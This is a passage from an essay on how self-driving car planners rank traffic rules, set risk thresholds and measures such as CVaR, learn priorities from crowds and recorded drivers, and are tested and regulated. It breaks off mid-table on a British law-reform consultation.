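Before comparing a risk with a threshold, the planner has to reduce a range of possible scores to one number. Designers can choose among four common measures, and can use different ones for different rules:

- The average multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results.
- The worst case is the highest score that has any chance of occurring.
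- Value at Risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest number d for which the probability of a score of d or less is at least α. At a level of 99%, the score stays within this number in at least 99% of cases.
- Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) at level α is the average score in the worst 1 − α of cases. At a level of 99%, it is the average over the worst 1%.

The general formula for CVaR also works when the boundary of the worst cases falls in the middle of a group with equal scores:

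CVaR<sub>α</sub> = minimum over b of [b + average of max(score − b, 0) ÷ (1 − α)]

The average can make a rare disaster look harmless, while the worst case is the same whether a crash is certain or has a one-in-a-billion chance. VaR doesn't measure how bad the worst cases are. If a collision has a probability of 0.5%, VaR at 99% is zero whether the car would hit someone at 5 km/h or at 50. VaR can also miss risks that add up. Two separate collision risks of 0.6% each have a VaR of zero at 99%, but together they come to about 1.2%, which is above the 1% cutoff. CVaR reflects both the probability and the severity of bad outcomes, but it depends most on rare events, which are the hardest to estimate.

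### Pedestrians who may read braking as an invitation

Wongpiromsarn works through the choice of measure in her pedestrian example, in which a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) is 25 m from a group of people on the pavement. She distinguishes four cases:

| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody enters the road | 0.98 |
| Someone enters whatever the car does | 0.001 |
| Someone enters if the car slows down at all | 0.009 |
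| Someone enters only if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s² | 0.01 |

The car has four options. It can hold its speed, brake gently at 1 m/s², brake hard at 4.5 m/s², or keep its speed and move 1 m out of its lane. The score for a collision is the square of the speed at impact. After 25 m of braking, this is

15² − 2 × braking × 25

which gives 175 for gentle braking and 0 for hard braking. The lane score is the distance out of the lane in metres. The traffic score is how far the car's lowest speed falls below the limit, and the comfort score is the square of any braking beyond a comfortable 1 m/s².

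| Option | Chance that someone steps out | Collision score if so | Lane | Traffic flow | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake gently | 1% | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake hard | 2% | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move over | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Gentle braking lowers the collision score by 22% but makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians think the car is letting them cross. The average score for holding speed is 0.001 × 225 = 0.225. For gentle braking it is (0.001 + 0.009) × 175 = 1.75, nearly eight times as much. The other two options score zero because they always avoid a collision.

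Other measures can reverse the order of the first two options. If the car holds its speed, only a fifth of the worst 0.5% of cases are collisions, so the CVaR at 99.5% is 225 ÷ 5 = 45. If it brakes gently, all of them are collisions, so the CVaR is 175. But the worst 0.1% of cases are all collisions under either option, so the CVaR at 99.9% depends only on severity. It is 225 for holding speed and 175 for gentle braking.

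| Option | Average | VaR at 99.5% | CVaR at 99.5% | CVaR at 99.9% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.225 | 0 | 45 | 225 | 225 |
| Brake gently | 1.75 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move over | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wongpiromsarn ranks collisions first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below them and incomparable with each other. If both of these lowest rules have a threshold of zero, the car chooses as follows:

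| Collision measure and threshold | Lane threshold below 1 m | Lane threshold of 1 m or more |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at 99.9%, threshold 0 | hold speed | hold speed or move over |
| VaR above 99.9%, threshold 0 | brake hard | move over |
| Average, threshold 0 | brake hard | move over |
| Worst case, threshold 200 | brake gently | move over |

In the first row, the planner in effect accepts any collision with a probability of up to 0.1%. In the next two rows, it accepts only options that avoid a collision in every case. With a small lane threshold, the car then stops for people who will almost certainly stay on the pavement. Raising the lane threshold from 0.99 m to 1 m makes it move over instead. Such a small change has this effect partly because the car has only four options. A real planner would probably also consider moving over by 0.9 m.

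Gentle braking is the top choice only with peculiar settings. The collision threshold must be at least 175, so the designer must accept hitting a pedestrian at 48 km/h, and the risk measure must be strict enough to rule out a hit at 54 km/h. The same applies if the designer uses CVaR over roughly the worst 0.13% of cases or fewer. The lane threshold must also be below 1 m, because otherwise moving over violates no rule and beats gentle braking on traffic flow.

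The car could therefore choose any of the four options, depending on the risk measures and thresholds, even though the ranking and violation scores stay the same. If a regulator fixed only the ranking and scores, whoever chose the measures and thresholds would decide what the car does. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could publish an ordinary rulebook for judging drives afterwards, and that designers could then add risk measures and thresholds for planning. Two manufacturers using the same rulebook this way could build cars that treat pedestrians very differently.

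### Merging within the thresholds

A planner with only four options can calculate the risk of each and compare them, but with a continuous range of trajectories it needs to search. The rulebook algorithms available in March 2026 could handle only averages of scores that add up along the trajectory. In September 2026, Wongpiromsarn published a method that works with any of the four measures. It treats the risk calculation as a black box that takes a plan and returns a number.

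The method describes a plan by a few adjustable numbers, so that the set of all plans forms a box with one dimension per number. It assumes a known limit L on how fast each risk can change as the plan changes. Knowing the risk at the centre of a box then limits the risk everywhere else in it:

risk at centre − L × radius ≤ risk anywhere in the box ≤ risk at centre + L × radius

The radius is the distance from the centre within which every plan in the box lies. Starting with the most important rule, the planner uses these bounds in a branch-and-bound search:

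1. Calculate the risk at the centre of each box and the bounds for the rest of it.
2. Discard a box if even its lower bound means more excess risk than the best plan found so far.
3. Once some plan meets the threshold, stop dividing any box whose upper bound also meets it, since all its plans are equally acceptable under this rule.
4. Cut the widest remaining undecided box in half and repeat. When no undecided boxes are left or time runs out, pass the surviving boxes and plans on to the next rule.

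If the risk at the centre of a box is 3, L is 2 and the radius is 0.5, every plan in the box has a risk between 2 and 4. With a threshold of 1, the excess risk is between 1 and 3, so the planner can discard the box if it already has a plan with an excess of 0.4.

The certified gap is the difference between the excess risk of the best plan found so far and the lowest bound among the remaining boxes. If the best plan has an excess of 0.4 and the lowest bound is 0.1, no plan left after applying the earlier rules can be more than 0.3 better. The bounds cover the whole range of plans, so the search doesn't get stuck around one starting trajectory, as sequential optimisation can. Wongpiromsarn proves that the gap is valid whenever the search stops and, under further assumptions, shrinks to zero as computing time grows.

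She tested the method in a simulated highway merge. The car starts at 15 m/s and has 5 seconds to enter the next lane between two vehicles also travelling at about 15 m/s, one starting about 45 m ahead and the other 35 m behind. Eight numbers describe the car's path. To estimate risk, the simulation runs each plan through the same 200 scenarios, in which the other drivers react promptly, late, weakly or not at all. The driver behind, for example, has a 10% chance of not reacting. The table lists the rules by rank, with the excess risk of the initial plan, which ignored the other vehicles, and of the final plan.

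| Rule | Risk measure | Threshold | Initial excess | Final excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with another vehicle | average of worst 5% | 0.015 m | 0 | 0 |
| Braking forced on the vehicle behind | average of worst 10% | 2.75 m/s² | 0.28 | 0 |
| Time missing from a three-second gap | average of worst 10% | 2 s | 0 | 0 |
| Discomfort from acceleration and curvature | none needed | 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

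The search took 0.66 milliseconds to find a plan that met the braking threshold and less than 22 milliseconds to reach its final plan. Its time limit was 50 milliseconds, which would allow 20 plans per second. The search used about 370 risk calculations.

Those times exclude the risk calculations. With 200 scenarios each, 370 calculations could require up to 74,000 simulated merges, and a car would have to finish them within the same 50 milliseconds. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces the simulation in practice, but the certified gap doesn't yet account for the network's errors. The limit L is also only an estimate. She calculates it by comparing random pairs of plans, which can only underestimate the steepest change, and then enlarges the result by a safety factor. If the factor is too small, the search may discard a box that contains the best plan.

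The merge is also an easy test of priorities. Even the initial plan met the collision threshold, so the search never had to reduce collision risk, and the final plan broke only the comfort rule. Every path ends in the new lane, so the car couldn't give up the merge and wait for a larger gap. A scenario in which no plan met the collision or braking threshold would better show how the method chooses which rules to break.

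The collision threshold can accept a plan that crashes. It allows an average overlap of 1.5 cm across the worst 5% of 200 scenarios, which is ten scenarios. A plan that overlaps another vehicle by 15 cm in one of them and by nothing in the other nine just meets the threshold, although any overlap is a crash. The overlap score also does not account for impact speed. The headway threshold similarly allows an average gap as short as one second in the worst 10% of cases, although the rule nominally requires three.

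### Who could justify a threshold

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) proposes a "maximum acceptable risk", above which a car may use a trajectory only if it has no other option. It points out that authorities already set such limits implicitly, for instance when they weigh the danger of faster driving against the flow of traffic to choose a town's speed limit. The United Nations body that works on vehicle regulations requires that a self-driving car cause no "non-tolerable risk", but that phrase sets no numerical limit. The paper suggests the current safety level of human drivers as a first indication of where to set the limit.

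Accident statistics describe whole journeys, though, while a planner needs a risk limit for a few seconds of driving. A limit that looks small for one manoeuvre can be far too high over a year. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car that holds its speed as it passes a group of pedestrians has a 0.1% chance of hitting one. If it passed ten such groups a day, it would hit someone about once every 100 days. To keep collisions to one per 1,000 years at that rate, the limit would need to be about one in 3.65 million per group. Her probabilities are useful for showing how the method works, but 0.1% is not a suggested threshold.

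Huemer objects to risk thresholds because risks add up. If two acts each have a risk slightly below the threshold, it permits each of them, whether or not the person also does the other. But their combined risk is above the threshold, so doing both is forbidden. A self-driving car may therefore be allowed to pass two trucks in a row if it judges each pass separately, but have to stop behind the second if it judges both passes as one plan.

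Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises the related problem that the verdict can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose ten pedestrians each have a 0.01% chance of stepping in front of the car, and the limit is 0.05%. A planner that checks them one by one ignores all of them, but if it checks them as a group, the risk is about 0.1%, which exceeds the limit. Wongpiromsarn's merging rule avoids one form of this problem by combining the vehicles in front and behind into a single collision score before measuring the risk. Giving each vehicle its own threshold would have allowed more total risk.

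Designers could instead give the car a risk budget for each hour or kilometre. But a car that had used most of its budget would wait behind a truck it would have passed earlier in the day, even though the street looked the same. A limit per manoeuvre, set low enough to keep the total risk acceptable over the expected number of manoeuvres, seems easier to explain to passengers and inspectors, even if it doesn't fully answer Huemer's objection.

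Choosing the number also means deciding how to distribute risks and benefits. *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020) discusses the same trade-off between safety and mobility in left turns, where a self-driving car can turn through small gaps in oncoming traffic or drive round the block to avoid turning left. To set the balance, engineers could study how people drive, ask how they want self-driving cars to behave, or look at how much they value safety and mobility in air travel. The essay argues that the balance also has to be compatible with each person's fair pursuit of their own interests. An average from surveys doesn't guarantee this. For example, turning through a small gap saves the passengers time, but a pedestrian at the junction shares the risk without benefiting.

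Even a low total risk can fall mostly on other people. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives the example of a car cutting in front of a slower vehicle. The manoeuvre may be objectively safe but still make the people in the slower vehicle feel seriously endangered. The paper proposes a planner that can minimize risk from the perspective of any road user. Wongpiromsarn's braking rule partly accounts for the other driver's perspective, because it limits how hard a merging car may make the driver behind brake. That driver would presumably want a say in whether the limit is 1 m/s² or 2.75 m/s².

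Engineers can estimate the risks and show how each threshold would affect crashes and delays, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger a pedestrian should accept so that a passenger can arrive sooner. A public body could at least set the limits for serious harm publicly and revise them as crash data accumulate, while manufacturers set the thresholds for comfort.

### When the prediction is wrong

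A threshold is only as good as the risk estimate the planner compares with it. When a car breaks a lower rule to reduce a risk, the violation is certain, but the benefit depends on a prediction. In the pedestrian example, moving over puts the car 1 m out of its lane every time, but in 99.9% of cases nobody would have stepped out.

Many small errors could change the choice. Hard braking at 4.5 m/s² stops the car in exactly 25 m, which is all the distance available. If the brakes respond a tenth of a second late, the car travels another 1.5 m before it starts to slow and reaches the pedestrians' position at 3.7 m/s, for a collision score of 13.5. Someone steps out in 2% of cases, so the average score rises from 0 to 0.27. That is higher than the 0.225 for not braking at all, although the collisions would be far milder.

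Ignoring people's reactions can even make a harmful manoeuvre look helpful. If a planner assumed that pedestrians would behave the same whatever the car did, it would calculate an average of 0.001 × 175 = 0.175 for gentle braking and choose it over holding speed. The average is actually 1.75. Gentle braking would be better than holding speed only if the chance that it would draw someone into the road were below about 1 in 3,500. To be 95% confident of that from observation alone, engineers would have to watch a car slow down for about 10,500 such groups without anyone stepping out in response.

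Moving over looks perfect partly because the example has no oncoming traffic. Suppose designers also scored a collision with an oncoming car as the square of the closing speed. If both cars were travelling at 15 m/s, the score would be 30² = 900. Moving over would then have a worse average score than holding speed if the chance of hitting an oncoming car that the sensors had missed were above 1 in 4,000. A planner that set this chance to zero would move over every time.

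Simulations can miss rare dangers too. If a pedestrian steps out in 0.1% of cases, a random set of 200 scenarios has an 82% chance of including none of them. The planner would then calculate a risk of zero under any of the four measures, including the worst case. Using the same 200 scenarios for every plan, as in the merging experiment, makes comparisons consistent, but it also means that a danger missing from the set is missed for every plan. Engineers can include more rare cases and give each a smaller weight, as long as they know which cases to include and roughly how likely they are.

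Searching through many plans also introduces bias, because the rule-breaking plans that seem safe enough will include a disproportionate number whose risk the planner has underestimated. Suppose 1,000 trajectories across the centre line all carry slightly more risk than the threshold allows, and the planner's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Some will probably appear to meet the threshold because the planner has underestimated their risk, and it will choose from among those.

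One safeguard is to compare the threshold with a cautious upper estimate of the risk, at least when a plan breaks a traffic rule. A car behind the truck would then cross the line only if the oncoming lane were acceptably safe even after allowing for what its sensors might have missed. If its view is poor, the allowance is large and the car waits. The car could also edge forward within its lane to see past the truck, which would shrink the allowance without breaking the rule. A planner that scores only the next few seconds doesn't count the benefit of a better view, so designers would have to add a rule that rewards it.

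## Where the ranking comes from and whether people agree with it

Every planning method so far starts from a ranking somebody has already chosen. Engineers can write the ranking themselves, take it from the law, ask people which of two trajectories they find more reasonable, or infer it from recordings of human drivers. These sources can produce different rankings for the same street.

### What engineers and lawmakers can supply

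Most published rankings come from engineers' own judgement. In *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks*, Anne Collin and three colleagues at a joint venture of Hyundai and Aptiv describe an iterative process in which developers use a draft rulebook to rank many trajectories in many scenarios, look for unintended results, and revise the rules or their order. This takes time, because even 14 rules form 91 pairs. Engineers can also correct only the mistakes that appear in situations they thought to test.

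Moral philosophy can give such a ranking some structure. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, engineers at Stanford University, proposed treating duties as constraints and outcomes that must be weighed against each other as costs. They ranked the duties. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding that collision would mean hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding it would break one of the duties above. Since strict constraints can rule out every trajectory, the solver may break one at a very high cost. Traffic laws could be treated as either constraints or costs. A driver who crosses a double yellow line to get round an obstacle treats the line as a cost.

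This division requires engineers to state which demands they regard as duties. But a constraint that the solver can break for a large penalty is just a term with a large weight in a sum. Moral theory is also little help with most of the 91 pairs, such as whether clearance from a parked car matters more than staying in the lane.

For emergencies, Robohub's *slow down that runaway ethical trolley* suggests the even simpler approach of weighting general rules such as slowing down, avoiding humans, avoiding obstacles and staying in the lane. A car often can't know who is in the next vehicle or how badly a crash would hurt them, so a more refined ranking might rest on guesses.

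Engineers can also infer priorities from the law's exceptions. British regulations let a driver cross a solid line to avoid an accident, so avoiding accidents outranks the line. They also let her cross it to pass a stationary vehicle but not a cyclist doing 12 mph, so progress outranks the line only in some cases. These priorities have public authority, but there are few of them. According to Collin and colleagues, Singapore's standards council has gone further than most by acknowledging that rules can conflict and advising developers to use a hierarchy of rules and violate it as little as possible.

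### Asking people which drive is more reasonable

In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Motional, tested an expert ranking against public opinion. They built 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 drives through them, then recruited 65 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each choice, a participant watched two videos of a car driving through the same scenario in different ways and picked the more reasonable one. Together, the participants made 40,560 choices across 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair. To take part, people needed a good record on the site, more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, and a passing score on a test with easy pairs.

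Experts had ranked 14 rules without seeing these choices. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users came first, then avoiding collisions with vehicles, then staying on the drivable area. Clearance from pedestrians ranked above driving on the correct side of the road, which ranked above clearance from other vehicles. The speed limit and lane keeping ranked among the lowest. Drives broke four rules on average, and about 4% broke none.

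The researchers needed one verdict per pair, so they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every drive a strength:

chance that a person picks x over y = strength of x ÷ (strength of x + strength of y)

A drive with three times the strength of another should win three quarters of the comparisons between them. Helou and colleagues treated the stronger drive in each pair as the correct answer and counted how often each method picked it.

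The rulebook left 118 pairs unranked, mostly because one drive came too close to a vehicle on the left and the other to a vehicle on the right, and the experts had not ranked those two rules against each other. On the rest, its ranking matched the crowd's choice 78.9% of the time. For the unranked pairs, the researchers added a small decision tree, fitted to the crowd's choices, that asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the violation scores. They also trained several models on the same 14 scores and tested them on scenarios left out of the training.

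| Method | All pairs | Pairs split 60–40 or closer | Pairs where over 90% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |

Logistic regression is in effect a weighted sum, with weights fitted to the crowd's choices. It did no better overall than the ranking, since the 0.7-point gap is well within the margins of error of about 2.5 points. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, did best but is much harder to explain.

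People often disagreed with each other too. They split 60–40 or closer on 180 pairs, or 11%, and more than 90% of them agreed on 763 pairs, or 45%. The median participant matched the crowd's verdict 84.1% of the time. Helou and colleagues therefore call the learned models comparable to human annotators, which is a little generous. The random forest agreed with the verdicts less often than 61% of the participants did, and the rulebook with the decision tree less often than 76%. (Participants had a small advantage, because their own votes counted towards the verdicts.)

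Among the pairs where nearly everyone agreed, the rulebook with the decision tree got about 13% wrong, or roughly 100 pairs. These errors are a stronger criticism than a low score on evenly split pairs, which may have no right answer.

### What the rulebook got wrong, and what the learned models got wrong

Several of the errors that Helou and colleagues examined came from how violations were scored, and the experts' ranking of the rules may have been fine. In one pair of drives, 33 of 34 people chose the drive that came closer to a pedestrian on the road, because the car was going much more slowly. The clearance rule already required more room at higher speeds, but the increase was too small. In another pair, all 14 people rejected a drive in which the car changed lanes to keep its distance from a pedestrian off the road. The required distance was apparently too large. A third pair showed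 that the rulebook had no rule about yielding at a crosswalk.

One error did come from strict ranking. All 14 people preferred a drive that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook ranked the second drive higher because it put staying on the correct side of the road above keeping clear of other vehicles. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data, which resembles the tolerances and risk thresholds discussed earlier.

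The learned models made a worse mistake on a pair in which the car hit either a vehicle or a vulnerable road user. Of 34 people, 29 preferred the drive that hit the vehicle. The rulebook ranked the drives the same way, but both the logistic regression and the random forest ranked hitting the person as better. About 14% of all pairs contained a collision, so the models had been trained on many examples. Accuracy counts this mistake the same as one about clearance from a parked car, so the random forest's lead of four percentage points in accuracy doesn't make it the safer choice.

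The viewers' choices aren't fully reliable here either. The videos didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit anything, which could explain why five people chose the other drive. Viewers also find it hard to judge speed and comfort from a simulation. The scenarios took place on two maps in sunny weather, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users never reacted to the car. The agreement rates of 78% and 82% therefore apply to a fairly narrow range of driving conditions.

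### How the question changes the answer

The way researchers present a situation can reverse people's judgement of it. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, asked 457 professional ethicists to rate the moral acceptability of everyday traffic stories from 1 to 10. In one story, a parent driving a child to school either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red. About half of the ethicists read the stories and the others watched them as animated videos.

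| Format | Driver obeys the traffic rule | Driver breaks the traffic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 4.94 | 3.28 |
| Text | 3.79 | 5.17 |

An engineer deciding whether traffic rules should rank above haste would reach opposite conclusions from the videos and the text. Readers of the text may have imagined circumstances that excused the driver, but the experiment can't confirm this. The driver's character mattered more than the traffic rule. A driver of good character, such as a caring parent, scored 2.39 points higher on average than one of bad character, such as an abusive parent. A self-driving car has no such backstory, so judgements of human drivers may not apply to it.

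People's answers can also depend on how capable they think the car is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) used pairs of legal drives, including a pair in which the car either stays behind a slow vehicle or overtakes it. Overtaking saves time, but the viewer has to trust the car to get back into its lane safely. Two people who weigh time against safety in the same way could choose differently because one doubts the car's steering. A ranking based on such choices could become outdated as cars improve or as people get used to them.

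*DriveCritic* (2025) paired recorded human trajectories that left their lane but made good progress with computer-generated ones that stayed in the lane but made less progress. The annotator preferred the human trajectory in most pairs. This supports the order that Halder and colleagues chose for their broken-down vehicle, which puts progress above lane keeping. But the annotator was a specialist with over five years of research experience in autonomous driving, and the researchers had picked cases where a standard rule-based score seemed likely to misjudge human driving. It would therefore be risky to conclude that the public generally ranks progress above lane keeping.

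*DriveJudge* (2026) criticises some of that dataset's pairs because both trajectories are equally good. In one typical case, the car creeps forward in one trajectory and stands still in the other. Forcing people to choose between them adds noise. The researchers removed such pairs and also collected labels for whether a trajectory is reasonable. A car that crosses a double yellow line because a truck has stopped in front of it is labelled reasonable, while one that drives in the opposite lane for too long is labelled unreasonable. For the double-parked truck, these labels suggest that crossing the line is acceptable if the car soon returns to its lane, so the violation score needs to include duration.

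### Learning from drivers who break the law

Recorded driving avoids some of these problems, because it shows the priorities people act on when their choices have real consequences. In inverse reinforcement learning, engineers record how people drive and then look for a cost function that scores the recorded trajectories better than the alternatives. Suppose one driver crosses a centre line by 1 m to avoid waiting 60 seconds, and another waits 20 seconds to avoid crossing it by 1 m. If they have the same priorities, they consider crossing the line by 1 m as bad as a delay of between 20 and 60 seconds.

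This method usually produces weights, and it is hard to get a strict ranking from it. If no recorded driver endangers a cyclist to save up to five minutes, the data fit both a rulebook that always puts the cyclist first and a weighted sum in which saving ten minutes would justify the danger. Engineers would have to rule out the second interpretation themselves. Recordings also contain few emergencies, when the highest-ranked rules matter most. Helou and colleagues note that simulated drives can cover rare and dangerous situations more easily, and they consider combining both kinds of data desirable.

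The main objection to learning from human drivers is that they speed and roll through stop signs. Suppose 700 of 1,000 recorded drivers roll through a quiet junction at walking pace and the other 300 stop. A network trained to imitate them would probably roll through too, and inverse reinforcement learning would give a full stop less weight than the two seconds it takes. Even if all 1,000 drivers got through unharmed, that wouldn't show that rolling through is safe, because the crash rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330 at the 95% confidence level.

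The usual reply is that engineers should separate common practice from acceptable practice. They could take the duty to stop from the law, rank it above anything the car learns from recordings, and use the recordings only for details such as how gently drivers brake before the line. They could also ask people to judge the recordings, as in *DriveJudge*, and train the car only on drives that people find reasonable. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues for a more ambitious standard, that cars trained by copying drivers should learn to behave as if they were virtuous drivers. Phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. Meeting this standard would mean learning from drivers with good judgement instead of the average driver, and somebody would still have to decide who those drivers are.

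Removing every illegal drive from the training data would be simpler, but it would also remove acceptable drives where the law has no suitable exception. The car would never see anyone cross a solid line to pass a double-parked truck, so it would learn to wait. Legal driving can also be riskier, as it may be on the highway in Wongpiromsarn's example, where most people speed. Removing illegal drives works best for stop signs, where obeying the law adds a few seconds and rarely endangers anyone. In the truck and highway cases, engineers can't tell from the recordings alone which illegal drives are acceptable.

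### ScenicRules

Engineers can use a ranking to test driving software. *ScenicRules*, the benchmark that Chang and colleagues published in February 2026, combines 19 ranked rules with a large set of simulated scenarios. Its grouped rulebook matched about 81% of the human choices from *The Reasonable Crowd*, where the older rulebook with its decision tree matched 78.4%. Tuning the new rulebook's parameters, such as the required clearances, raised its agreement to 81.8%, about the same as the random forest. These differences are small given margins of error of around 2 points. The new rulebook wasn't fitted to the data, but it isn't entirely independent of the earlier work, since it takes some of its rules from *The Reasonable Crowd* and Wongpiromsarn co-wrote both papers.

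The scenarios are programs in Scenic, a language that describes a traffic situation with ranges instead of fixed numbers. For example, a program can place an oncoming car at a junction and give it a speed between 7 and 10 m/s, and each simulation picks a value from that range. There are over a million possible combinations of manoeuvres and positions with up to three other road users. Chang and colleagues therefore limited themselves to scenarios with two other vehicles, with or without a pedestrian. They selected 100 of each kind, each time adding the scenario that differed most from those already chosen. There are 3,232 distinct scenarios with a pedestrian, each described by seven attributes, and every scenario they left out differs from at least one selected scenario in at most two of them.

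They added 27 near-accidents based on collision reports published by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. A language model turned a one-paragraph summary of each report into a Scenic program, which usually needed only minor corrections by hand.

The researchers tested two simple driving agents: a rule-based planner that follows a given path, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator MetaDrive. Each agent drove every scenario 30 times, while a search program used the results so far to look for settings that would cause more serious violations. The average error in the table is the weighted count of broken rules described earlier, scaled so that breaking every rule scores 1.

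| Scenarios | Runs with a violation: rule-based | Runs with a violation: learned | Average error: rule-based | Average error: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrian | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

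The rule-based planner did better in common scenarios, but in near-accidents its average error was at least about twice the learned agent's. The learned agent broke every rule at least once, and the rule-based planner broke all but one. Chang and colleagues don't report how often each agent broke each rule, so it isn't clear which priorities the agents handled worst. The error of 0.470 suggests frequent collisions, because the top-ranked rule alone accounts for more than half of the maximum error.

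The researchers describe two runs of one scenario, in which the car goes straight through a junction while an oncoming vehicle turns left across its path. In one run the car fails to yield and crashes. In the other it swerves and avoids the crash, but leaves the drivable area, its lane and the correct side of the road. The second run breaks as many rules as the first but is clearly better under the ranking.

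The search program was designed to find problem situations, so the high percentages don't show how often these agents break rules in ordinary traffic. A violation also doesn't prove that an agent chose badly, because in a near-accident there may be no trajectory that obeys all the rules. The benchmark doesn't check whether the agent could have done better.

### Using a ranking as a pass mark

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* does make that check, since its pass-or-fail test rejects a drive only if the method can find a better one. But the method assumes that the examiner knows where everyone else was throughout the drive. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the examiner can find a trajectory that slows down before she appears, and the car fails even though it couldn't have known she was there. A fairer test would look for a better trajectory using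 only what the car could have known at each moment.

Collin and colleagues prefer rules that an outsider can score from what happened, without access to the car's internal state. A regulator could then test any company's car in the same way, whether it uses explicit rules or a neural network. But scoring this way makes it harder to tell bad luck from bad judgement in a single drive, though luck should mostly even out over thousands of drives.

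They also use a rulebook to find mistakes in the specification before anyone builds the car. In their example, a parked car stands in the lane, the destination is just beyond it, and the law forbids crossing the lane boundary. Clearance ranks first, lane keeping second and arrival time third. In a wide lane, the best trajectory passes the parked car without leaving the lane, but in a narrow lane it stops behind the parked car forever. A planner that stops there has followed its specification, so any fault lies with the rulebook. Developers who don't want this result can change the order, or require less clearance at low speed so that the car can creep past.

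In road tests, violation scores can give early warning of problems. If a car often comes a little too close to others, its scores will show this long before it has a serious near miss, and engineers can then test more situations of that kind. Even with a rulebook, Collin and colleagues would require statistical evidence from many miles of driving to demonstrate safety.

A rulebook doesn't specify which situations an examiner should test, a question De Freitas, Censi and colleagues take up in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021). A human driving test covers only a few manoeuvres because examiners presume that people have the common sense to handle the rest. De Freitas and colleagues argue that self-driving cars aren't given this presumption and probably shouldn't be, so their test should include common sense. An earlier article, *Doubting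 Driverless Dilemmas*, had dismissed trolley-style dilemmas as too contrived to guide engineering or policy. Like those dilemmas, the tests proposed in 2021 are meant to reveal how a car sets its priorities, but they use realistic driving situations instead of unavoidable deaths.

According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *driverless dilemmas instilling human common sense aboard autonomous vehicles*, the goal is for cars to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. To test for these qualities, an examiner could, for example, park a truck in the lane and vary the gap in oncoming traffic, the view past the truck and the kind of centre line. A car that never passes the truck may be predictable but not reasonable. The list doesn't settle such conflicts, so the examiner would still need a ranking of the qualities or a panel of people to judge the drive.

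### Whether manufacturers would rank progress too high

Companies that write their own rankings have a financial interest in the result. A robotaxi that waits five minutes behind a truck loses five minutes of fares, and its passenger may choose a competitor next time. The cyclist who gets 20 cm less room when the car squeezes past isn't a customer. A company could therefore be tempted to put progress or comfort above rules that protect other people.

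Published rankings show little sign of this. Chang and colleagues put progress and comfort at the very bottom, and Halder and colleagues put progress second, below avoiding collisions. But these are research papers, and a company's cars may use a different ranking. Chang and colleagues mention a Tesla that moved into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. They may be right, but a puddle can also hide a pothole, and one manoeuvre is weak evidence of a general priority.

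Companies also have reasons to be too cautious. A serious crash can cost them far more than many hours of lost fares, and they don't pay other drivers for the delays a hesitant robotaxi causes. Fear of liability could also lead a company to put avoiding blame ahead of avoiding harm, as in the ranking of collisions by fault. A regulator who worried only about companies favoring speed and profit would miss both problems.

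Publishing the ranking wouldn't be enough to prevent abuse. A company could truthfully say that clearance from cyclists ranks above progress, but set the required clearance so low that the rule hardly ever applies. An inspector could test the car itself by placing a dummy cyclist next to a parked truck and varying the expected delay from ten seconds to one minute to ten minutes. If the car leaves less room when the delay is longer, it is trading the cyclist's safety for time, whatever its published ranking. If it leaves the same small gap every time, the ranking may be genuine, and the inspector should ask who decided that the gap was large enough.

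## What the law allows and who may grant an exception

A company can program its cars to rank keeping traffic moving above staying on their side of the centre line, but this doesn't change the law. When a self-driving car crosses a line that the law normally forbids it to cross, somebody has decided that it may. The legislature can decide in advance by writing an exception, as British law does for passing stationary vehicles. It can also leave the decision to the manufacturer, to a person in a control room, or to a court afterwards. Britain, Germany, California and Texas combine these options in different ways.

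### What Britain asked about breaking the rules

In 2019, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales, which advise on law reform, published the responses to a consultation on self-driving cars. One question was whether a car should ever mount the pavement. Of the 124 people and organisations that answered, these numbers expressly supported it:

| Reason for mounting the pavement | In favour |
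|---|---|
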